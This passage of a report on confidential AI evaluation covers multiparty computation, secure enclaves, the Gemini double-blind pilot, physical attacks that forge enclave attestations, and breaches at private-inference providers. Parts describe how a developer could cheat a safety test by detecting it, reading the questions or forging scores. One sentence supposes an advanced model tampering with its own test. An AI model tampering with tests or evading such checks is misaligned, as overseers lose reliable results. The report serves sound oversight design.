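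ISRG reported that the system was running in eleven states and Washington, D.C., and had processed over two billion device metrics. Researchers in Washington State later combined the counts with other data to estimate how many infections the notifications had prevented.

Keeping the servers apart in this system was an engineering problem as well as a legal one. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, explains that the partners put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's so that no one could reassemble the shares. Connecting the servers securely took a chain of credential exchanges, and a mistake in any of the settings could have undone the cryptographic protection. Testing was also hard, because a corrupted intermediate result looks exactly like a valid one. ISRG's engineers later helped write internet standards for this kind of measurement, so that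 other projects would not have to build everything from scratch.

### What decided success

In Estonia, the Data Protection Inspectorate reviewed the plan at length and ruled in January 2014 that the study would not involve processing personal data. The agencies still did not load the real records until March 2015. A later legal analysis for a European research project reached the same conclusion as the ruling, with the warning that it could not be generalised. Somebody has to check each study plan to ensure that the system publishes only summary statistics.

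The finance ministry's IT centre also reviewed the software's source code and judged the engineering good. It had no cryptographers who could assess the protocols, so it relied on other researchers' reviews of them. Although secret sharing meant that the agencies did not have to trust any one server operator, they still had to trust experts whose work they could not check.

*PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study for the Open Data Institute, found that the Boston project took two years to launch and used more resources on engaging participants than on the technology. Companies filled in an Excel spreadsheet and submitted it through a web browser at any time in a window of about two weeks, and they could resubmit if they found a mistake. The university chose a semi-honest protocol that business leaders could understand. It keeps the data secret only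 if the university and the council don't collude, and both would risk reputational damage and legal liability if they did.

Each project also had a convener that participants already dealt with, such as the mayor's office in Boston or the growers' association in Denmark. Without one, a company has little reason to send even encrypted payroll data to a group of researchers.

An ordinary trusted third party was not an option in Boston or Estonia. The Boston council looked for one, but the candidates declined because they feared lawsuits. In Estonia, the tax board's policy ruled out giving the linked records to an outside analyst. The Danish case is less clear. Bogetoft and colleagues say a consultancy would have been very expensive, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the researchers built the auction for free. Their better argument is that Danisco and the growers would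 still have had to agree on who at the consultancy could see the bids and who would be liable for a leak. In a survey after the bidding, 78% of the farmers surveyed agreed that confidentiality was important.

In 2011 an Estonian technology trade association twice used multiparty computation to collect financial figures from its members. Three companies hosted the servers, but Talviste points out that one person administered all of them and could have recombined the data. The association's board then decided it did not need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. If participants are willing to show their figures to the organiser, multiparty computation adds work for little benefit.

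### AI oversight questions of the same kind

An overseer could answer some questions about AI with only this sort of arithmetic. It might want to know how many serious incidents the leading developers recorded between them last quarter, or how much computing power they used for training in total. It might also ask whether every company spends at least an agreed share of its research budget on safety, or how many accounts banned for seeking help with weapons appear on more than one company's list. Answering these questions takes sums, comparisons and record matching, on far fewer records than the Estonian study used.

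The small number of leading developers makes the privacy problem harder. Five companies that publish a total are in nearly the same position as Ash, Birch and Cedar, and four could pool their figures to work out the fifth's. Adding noise helps less than it did in Massachusetts, where an error of 45 people hardly matters in a workforce of 760,000. The same error would make an incident total of 30 useless. A safer design would release only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the industry total exceeded a threshold agreed in advance.

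Getting truthful figures is a bigger difficulty. Danish farmers had an interest in the auction working properly, and Estonia's agencies had collected their records for other purposes. An AI company has an obvious reason to report few incidents, and because its figure is secret, nobody would notice if it were implausibly low. One remedy is for each company to publish a cryptographic commitment to its figure and the incident log behind it. A visiting auditor could later check the log against the commitment, provided the protocol also proved that the company had entered the committed figure. The companies would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, since nobody could look at the entries afterwards and correct for different definitions.

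For many of these questions, a regulator with the power to demand reports would be simpler and better. It could add up the figures and would learn which company had the problem. Multiparty computation is more useful when no such regulator exists, for example when the developers are in rival states, or when companies will volunteer figures only if nobody can trace the figures back to them.

### Why not run the whole model this way?

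A double-blind evaluation could in principle run on shares of the weights and the questions, but it would take a lot of computation. A language model multiplies its inputs by billions of weights. Between these multiplications it applies curved functions, which multiparty systems usually approximate by comparing hidden numbers with a few cut-off points. The Danish auction needed about 12 comparisons in total, while LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, applies one such function about 350,000 times for every token (a word or part of a word).

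In 2023 Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* that their three-server system took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. At that speed a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours, and a test of 100 such answers, run one after another, would take about 174 days. Later systems are faster, especially those that use graphics processors. But even at a hundred times the speed, or three seconds a token, the test would still take almost two days, and LLaMA-7B is far smaller than today's leading models. Current models also often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a test that has a model work as an agent may run to millions. At three seconds a token, a million tokens would take about 35 days.

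A leak would also do more harm than in the earlier projects. If enough servers colluded in Boston, they would learn some companies' pay totals, whereas here they would obtain the model's weights. The developer could guard against this by running one server itself and using a scheme that needs every share to reconstruct anything, but that would not make the computation faster.

Secure enclaves avoid most of this overhead because the chip computes on the data directly. Bogetoft and colleagues objected to running the auction on secure hardware because a single box would hold all the confidential data in readable form, and somebody would still have to install, administer and update it. They suggested that each party use such hardware to protect its own server instead. That was practical for a sugar beet auction, but the evaluator of a large AI model has to weigh the same objection against a test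 that could take months without an enclave.

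## How can an outsider test a model in a secure enclave without seeing its weights?

In an enclave test, the developer and the evaluator each send an encrypted file to a protected area of one computer. Software in the enclave decrypts both files, runs the test and releases only the result both sides agreed to release. Neither side receives the other's file. Three projects had tried this with language models by late 2026, but only one used a commercial model and unpublished questions.

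### Why the evaluator needs secrecy too

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that most proposals for outside testing protect only the developer, although the evaluator also has secrets. It describes a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs to run the developer's weights. The developer wants to be sure that the evaluator runs only the agreed tests, and the easiest way to check is to watch the testing, which would reveal the evaluator's questions.

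A test might measure whether a model refuses to help with nerve agents. If the test questions leak into the training data, the model may refuse every one of them and still answer a rephrased version. A 2026 study by Schaeffer and co-authors, cited by Trask, Messing and colleagues, found that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models.

A company that knows how a test works can use that knowledge to cheat. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls whenever it did not detect a test. Bucknall and colleagues, who give this example, suspect that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. An AI developer that hosts a test on its own API can cheat more easily, because it usually knows when the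 test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Evaluators cannot check a developer's promise not to log their test questions. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions that they were willing to risk exposing, and withheld their fully private questions.

Keeping the test method secret from the developer can also make a test worse. After the evaluation group METR (then called ARC) audited a model from the AI developer Anthropic, the company's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can instead give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. An enclave also allows a compromise: the two sides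 can discuss the method openly and hide only the questions.

### From agreed code to agreed result

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions about pathogens and a developer has an unreleased model. They first agree on a program that loads the model, asks it the questions and scores the answers. To write the program, they can exchange dummies, such as a fake model that accepts text in the same format, much as OpenSAFELY's users work on dummy records. Both sides then read the program, because an enclave hides data from the machine's operator but runs whatever code it receives. The hardware would not stop a line of code that sent the questions to the developer.

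Each side may also have code it doesn't want to show, since the developer's inference code and the evaluator's scoring method may both contain trade secrets. In the design by Trask, Messing and colleagues, either side can black out parts of its code, and a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. Those functions do things like adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and none of them can send data anywhere. This check guards against leaks, but hidden arithmetic could still make the model more cautious during the test than it is elsewhere.

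One party then rents the enclave and starts it. During startup, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. Engineers call these hashes measurements, and changing a single line of code in any layer changes them. The enclave also generates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave, so anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only this enclave can read. Finally, the chip signs a report, called the attestation, that contains the measurements, the public key and a random number that the checking party has just supplied.

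The random number prevents a dishonest operator from replaying an old report from a machine whose software has since changed. The public key prevents the operator from showing a genuine report from an enclave running the expected software while collecting the files on a different computer. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a real chip and not from software imitating one.

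The measurements are only long numbers, so both sides need to know which software produces them. If the software is open source and its builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source code always gives an identical file, either side can build it and compare the measurements. A party without the skill to do this can rely on somebody else's build, and a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing the mismatch. The chip's firmware is closed, so everybody has to trust Intel or AMD for that layer.

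Attestation describes software only at the moment it loads, so the agreed system must have no remote login or any other way to change the code afterwards. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to tamper with its own test, the hashes would stop matching and the enclave would halt. Measuring the software at loading would not be enough to detect this, so designers would have to add checks that run during the test.

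If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights with its own key, encrypts that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both to the enclave. The evaluator does the same with the questions. The enclave recovers the two keys, decrypts the files inside its protected memory and runs the program. It then sends the result to the party named in the agreement, deletes everything and shuts down.

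Companies have begun to automate the key release. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE in which a separate key broker checks the attestation and withholds the decryption key if anything differs from the developer's conditions. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on real Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware, but its public demonstration uses made-up evidence on an ordinary computer. The scheme also cannot detect an attacker who has already extracted a signing key from a chip, a weakness that all enclave tests share.

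### How much does a result give away?

A test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, from 0 to 1,000. One score therefore carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97), where a bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. More detailed results raise that limit quickly.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Score out of 1,000 | about 10 bits |
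| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 bits |
| Full text of 1,000 answers, 500 tokens each | about 8.3 million bits |

The last row is based on a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Real sentences are far more predictable, so the true total would be lower, but still far more than 10 bits.

Even the output in the last row is small compared with the weights. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. An evaluator would need about 12.8 billion runs to smuggle the weights out disguised as test scores, or about 15,000 runs to smuggle them out disguised as answers. Small secrets are harder to protect because they fit in a single output. For example, developers often keep a model's number of layers confidential, but ten bits are enough to state it, and an evaluator could write a program that outputs this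 number in place of the score. A limit on output size would not prevent this, so the developer has to read the program.

A developer who could read the full transcripts would learn many of the questions. But an evaluator often wants to read the answers, since an automatic scorer may miss a subtle failure. The obvious solution is to encrypt the transcripts so that only the evaluator can open them. The evaluator then sees roughly what an ordinary customer sees.

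After the test, the evaluator knows the result, the fingerprint of the tested model and whatever the agreed program revealed about the model's format. The developer knows that a test took place and how long it ran, and learns the score if the parties agreed to share it.

### Trials with nothing to hide

In 2024 OpenMined, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, tried the procedure on an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor with enclave support. They used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent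 the other 27 minutes or so setting up and approving the computation.

The trial showed that two organisations could work through the steps together, but it could not show that either would trust the enclave with a real secret. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers display for secure websites.

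*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete design, built at the University of Cambridge. An enclave runs the audit program in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the attestation. It then signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. The team tested the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights Meta had already published, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

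Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors without graphics chips, so the team had to shrink the model by storing each weight in 4 bits. The shrunken model scored 51.4% on the general knowledge test and produced 1.84 tokens per second. A higher-precision version, which ran on a graphics chip and could take in longer texts, scored 58.9% and produced 202 tokens per second. The enclave itself caused very little of the difference in speed, since the same number of processor cores without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens per second.

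The cost of using an enclave is less clear than the paper suggests. Schnabl and colleagues report that it costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but the second ratio matches the cost of their run without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics processor, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive.

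Even so, this was much faster than multiparty computation. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes, whereas the PUMA system needed nearly 42 hours for a model of similar size. Graphics processors with enclave support should remove most of the remaining delay. NVIDIA's engineers say the H100 loses less than 5% of its speed. OpenMined repeats this figure in both of its reports but did not measure it in its own tests.

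### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Two outside organisations, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

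Google loaded the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted its prompts, then decrypted the responses and judged them itself. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and that the evaluators never saw the weights.

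The pilot's main achievement was that organisations with real secrets agreed to load them into a shared machine, after their lawyers and security staff had examined the arrangement. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives a score or any other finding about Gemini, so outsiders can't tell whether it did well or whether hiding the questions made a difference.

In the announcement, Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stays private. The technical report qualifies this claim. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or confine it to the agreed list of functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private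 signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter little to Google, because the weights stayed on its own cloud, but AVERI and Singapore's institute had to trust Google considerably more than "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is supposed to stay secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the developer from whom the evaluators were hiding their questions. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and I would be surprised if it had.

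 A stronger design would put the enclave on a neutral company's cloud and have the evaluators verify the attestation themselves.

The model was also an easy case. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before the announcement, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a later generation of the same line. The tested model fitted on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors to hold it. Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next step is clusters of enclaves. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between processors in a cluster could leak details of the model.

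Both of OpenMined's teams found that human work takes up most of the time, rather than computation. Lawyers must draft agreements and engineers must review code, and a developer that releases a new model every few months would have to repeat some of that work each time. Standard contracts and a standard test program would probably save more time than faster chips.

*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical models on patient data inside enclaves, without exposing the data or the models' code.

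The United States government has so far announced only research. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a March 2026 agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British and Singaporean institutes. They plan to study how to test AI when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards, but the announcement reports no completed test.

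### Is the tested model the one in use?

A verified score covers only the tested file, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version customers find most useful may not be the one that does best in a safety test. If the developer also serves customers from enclaves, attestation can show them that they are getting the tested model. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the serving enclave fetches the audit record from the public log and won't start unless the weights match the fingerprint in that record. The customer's software checks the attestation before it sends a prompt. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit score. A customer who received instructions for making a weapon could show that statement to a regulator as proof that an audited model had produced them.

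Parts of this already exist commercially. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and changing it can change the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it had built a confidential serving platform with Apple for Apple's Private Cloud Compute. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November, and describes public logs that auditors can use to check later which code ran on a given day. Companies offer these services mainly to assure customers that nobody reads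 their prompts, but an overseer could use the same attestations to check which model is answering.

However, any change to a model changes its fingerprint, so every update needs a new test or a rule about which changes are small enough to skip one. Developers may also compress a model before serving it. Schnabl and colleagues handle this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the smaller file came from the larger one. The two versions may still behave differently, and the general knowledge scores that Schnabl and colleagues report suggest that the difference can matter.

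Evaluators who want to know the most that a model can do often need a version without safety training, because refusals would hide its abilities. That version will never have the same fingerprint as the one on sale, so an overseer would need a signed record of how the developer turned one into the other, and probably a separate test of the finished product. If a developer won't serve its model from enclaves at all, a zero-knowledge proof might establish the model's identity instead, but it would require much more computation.

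### What the European Union can demand

Developers took part in these pilots voluntarily, but in the European Union the Commission can now compel them to give access. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 92*). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

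The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the kinds of access the Commission may ask for: an API, the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach. It sets the deadline and can require a minimum speed. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede it.

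The regulation also protects the evaluator's secrets by letting the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This gives a legal answer to Bucknall and colleagues' complaint, but the Commission would still have to take the developer's word that the logs were off. An enclave could let the Commission check this, because the attestation would show that the approved software contained no logging.

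An enclave test with a fixed set of questions could satisfy the regulation and would protect both sides better than an API. A developer could argue that requesting the weights is excessive when the Commission only wants a score. But the Commission chooses the means of access, so a developer cannot insist on an enclave.

The pilots' design would suit an open-ended investigation poorly. An investigator who gets a strange answer will want to ask follow-up questions, look at the model's internal activity, or alter it and try again. But in the pilots, the developer had to approve each program before it ran. A developer with that veto could block an awkward line of inquiry, which looks like the sort of impediment the regulation forbids.

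The Commission could be allowed to run any program it likes inside the enclave, with a limit only on how much data comes out. At one megabyte a day, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 2,700 years. The limit wouldn't protect trade secrets short enough to fit under it, so for those the developer would depend on the confidentiality rules that bind the Commission and its experts.

Independent experts may be the best reason for the Commission to use enclaves. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, so it will probably need outside help. The regulation lets the Commission appoint such experts after checking their security and any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. An expert who works through an enclave holds no copy of the weights, so a small research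 group could take part without first building defences strong enough to protect a leading model.

The Commission has begun by questioning AI companies rather than testing their models. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

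## How far can secure enclaves be trusted?

Chipmakers designed server enclaves for customers who rent a computer and don't want the cloud company to read their data. The design assumes that the machine is in a guarded building where nobody attacks the hardware. *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic published, divides the roles in such an arrangement among a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. In an audit, the model owner and the service provider may be the same company, as in the Gemini pilot.

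A cloud company has little reason to break into its customers' machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google specialist, who argues that a single whistleblower could destroy such a business. A developer about to fail a safety test has much more to gain from cheating once. It also has skilled engineers and as much time alone with the machine as it likes. A state with a secret military project has even less to fear from whistleblowers.

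The harm an attack could do depends on where the machine is. If it is on the developer's premises, the developer might read the test questions or forge the score, but the weights are in no new danger. The weights are at risk if the machine is on the evaluator's premises.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves in server processors, all of which required physical access to the machine. SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave products, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

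| Attack | What failed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | about $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 | under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, and through them Nvidia's confidential computing | under $1,000 |

The Hacker News reported that researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could carry it out with second-hand equipment. The researchers extracted secret signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to forge attestations that passed the normal checks.

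The forgeries extended to Nvidia's graphics processors, because Nvidia's system relies on the enclave in the main processor, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains. The researchers could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and run AI software without protection. A developer who did this in an audit could read the evaluator's questions or substitute a different model for the one it had promised. The Gemini pilot, ten months later, used the same pairing of Intel and Nvidia chips, so its evaluators depended on Google's control of its own building.

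Intel (2025) replied that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

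Intel and AMD can fairly say that their technical documents had already warned that enclaves do not fully protect against someone with physical access. But many companies sell enclave-based services on the promise that customers need not trust the operator. If the developer hosts the test, an overseer can't rely on that promise or exclude physical attacks as the chipmakers do, because the developer has physical access and is the attacker the overseer is most worried about.

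Existing chips will stay vulnerable. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with a software update, and stronger encryption is hard to scale to the large memories of servers. AMD had added a feature to its newest processors to stop earlier, related attacks, but it did not stop this one. In the nearest-term change that *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* identifies, a data center's operator would sign a statement that a particular chip is in its custody, and the encryption would stay as it is. Intel has specified a way to do this, but had not yet released the tools when the essay appeared.

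### The manufacturer's keys

Even if the machine is perfectly guarded, trusting an enclave also means trusting whoever holds the manufacturer's root keys, because they could certify a fake enclave without touching any hardware. The same essay argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep such keys for every processor they ship, and that a government could force them to hand the keys over, though it describes this part as speculative.

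The legal instrument it refers to is the national security letter, a US demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. Using one to obtain signing keys would stretch the law, but a government that badly wanted the keys could also try a court order or espionage.

According to the essay, an attacker needs both the manufacturer's keys and the operator's control over the machine's surroundings. A developer that hosts its own audit already has that control, so it lacks only the keys. Collusion with the manufacturer is unlikely when a British institute tests a commercial model, because Intel gains nothing from helping a developer cheat, but it is a serious concern between rival states. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a Chinese overseer checking an American project would have to rely on signatures from firms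 that answer to the US government.

### What happened to private inference in 2026

Private inference services use enclaves to hide customers' prompts from the provider. They have given us far more experience with enclaves in daily use than the few audit pilots have, and some of these services had problems in 2026.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, writes that the security company Dragos planted canaries in about two million prompts to AI services. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If somebody tried to use a key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. They found signs of breaches at at least three providers.

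OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such providers, then cut off three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for one model, also lost their "zero data retention" label, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but Miller reports in his November assessment that one was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. Enclave providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one case in three is more than their share of traffic would predict, but three cases are too few to show that they are worse than other providers.

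The breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attack also went through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave's protection. Miller concludes that a properly used enclave should have stopped it. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an unrelated incident in the summer, when an attacker used a bug in the company's API to change other customers' confidential machines.

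At another provider, NEAR AI, the fault was inside the enclave. An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as one server processed them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software it contains. The attestation could be accurate and still not help, because the approved program itself contained the flaw.

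Neither attacker needed physical access or a stolen signing key. Miller blames an ad hoc approach to auditing. Apart from one 2025 review of a shared component, he knows of no professional audit of the software behind these services, and of no provider with a bug bounty that covers it. Volunteers do much of the checking. One small company, teemoon, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases and noticed in August that certain control functions needed no password, but it missed the two other flaws that let the attacker reach and exploit those functions. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, also missed an encryption flaw in a third service, Venice, that could let an insider read the model's answers.

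Meta commissioned an audit of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI features before launching them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised message privacy. Meta patched them all, but they show that even a company with its resources can make serious mistakes when it first builds such a system.

An enclave for a safety test should be easier to defend than any of these services. It runs one agreed program for a few hours and accepts files from only two known parties, whereas a public service takes requests from anyone. But it still needs software like SGLang to run the model, and one of the two parties may be the attacker.

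Evaluators could borrow the canary technique by putting an invented fact in a secret question and later checking whether the developer's next model reproduces it. This would catch a developer that trained on the questions, but not one that only read them and adjusted its model by hand.

### Defences, and what each restores

Chipmakers assume that whoever has physical access to the machine is not the attacker, and moving it to neutral premises restores that assumption. A large cloud data center has guards, biometric locks and cameras, and tampering with a server there would probably require several people, who might talk. A neutral host is harder to find than a secure one, because the cloud providers Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build models themselves and have invested in other developers.

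The evaluator also has to know that the machine is where it is supposed to be, because a standard attestation shows which code is running but not where. Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations include the cloud company's own signature, which helps. Chuang and colleagues recommend, as the stricter approach, approving individual chips in advance and sending secrets only to those. An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a given chip is under a given provider's control. This is too slow for a network of thousands of machines but would be manageable for an audit that uses one server or a small cluster.

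If the machine has to stay with the developer, a tamper-evident enclosure can restore some of the physical protection that the building no longer provides. It shows inspectors afterwards that somebody opened it, but it doesn't stop an attack. This makes it more useful for protecting the test score than the test questions, because the overseer can throw out a suspect score and repeat the test but can't make the developer forget questions it has read. A chip that destroys its own key when someone probes it would be better. Researchers are working on this, along with open chip designs that outsiders could inspect, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* expects them to take years.

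Joint inspection covers the periods before and during the test. Both sides could choose a server at random from a supplier's stock, open it together, seal it and keep someone in the room until the run ends. Each side's engineers would then guard against tampering by the other's. Occasional visits would not be enough because, according to the essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes.

Using chips from several makers reduces the dependence on any one company's keys. The parties run the same test on, for example, an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and investigate if the scores differ by more than small numerical differences between the chips would explain. But this makes secrecy harder to protect, because every extra machine that holds the weights and the questions is another place they can leak from. Suppose there are three machines, each with an independent 10% chance of being compromised.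 The chance that all three are compromised, and could be made to report the same false score, is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In practice the risks are not fully independent, since TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD.

Public logs of attestations partly restore the ability to check a test afterwards. If the developer has to log each attestation when the test runs, outsiders can trace a newly discovered flaw to the tests it affected. Someone who steals a signing key later also can't add a forged report to the earlier log. But a log does not reveal a forgery made with a stolen key at the time of the test, because the forged report looks genuine. A public record also helps only if somebody competent reads it in time, as NEAR AI's customers discovered.

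### Which audits can rely on enclaves today

Enclaves are good enough to protect a developer's weights from an evaluator who has no physical access to the machine, provided the developer checks the program and the output. They also suit routine tests of a commercial model on a neutral cloud, if the evaluator can replace leaked questions and the score is only one of several pieces of evidence. They can also show that a company is serving the tested version of its model, at least well enough to catch mistakes and casual substitutions.

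Secure enclaves are not enough when the developer hosts the machine and a single result decides whether it may release a dangerous model. They are also not enough to protect test questions that would be hazardous if leaked. In both cases, the overseer needs a neutral site and inspectors who stay with the machine, and should still treat an unexpectedly good score with some suspicion.

Permanent monitoring is harder still. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that enclaves could help enforce rules against misuse without anybody collecting users' chats. This could work with developers that broadly want to comply, but a developer determined to evade the rules would have thousands of machines in its own buildings for years, and inspectors could not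 watch them all. Between rival states, today's enclaves should not be the main safeguard, since one side would control the building and the chips' manufacturers would answer to one of the two governments.

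## What can zero-knowledge proofs show about an AI model?

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. Trust in the proof depends on well-studied mathematics and a checking program that anyone can run, whereas trust in an attestation depends on a chip, its manufacturer and whoever controls the building. That makes these proofs attractive between rival states, and in any audit where the developer hosts the machine. Their main drawback is computing time, as the fastest published system for a very large model still needs 70 to 95 times as much as an ordinary run of the model.

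The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. It then runs the model on a prompt, returns the answer and produces a proof, a file that the customer or overseer checks against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If the developer used a cheaper model, or an intruder changed the answer on its way out, nobody could feasibly produce a proof that passes the check.

### Checking a product without redoing it

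A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a multiplication with far less work than it takes to do it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying A by B gives C:

| A | B | Claimed product C |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

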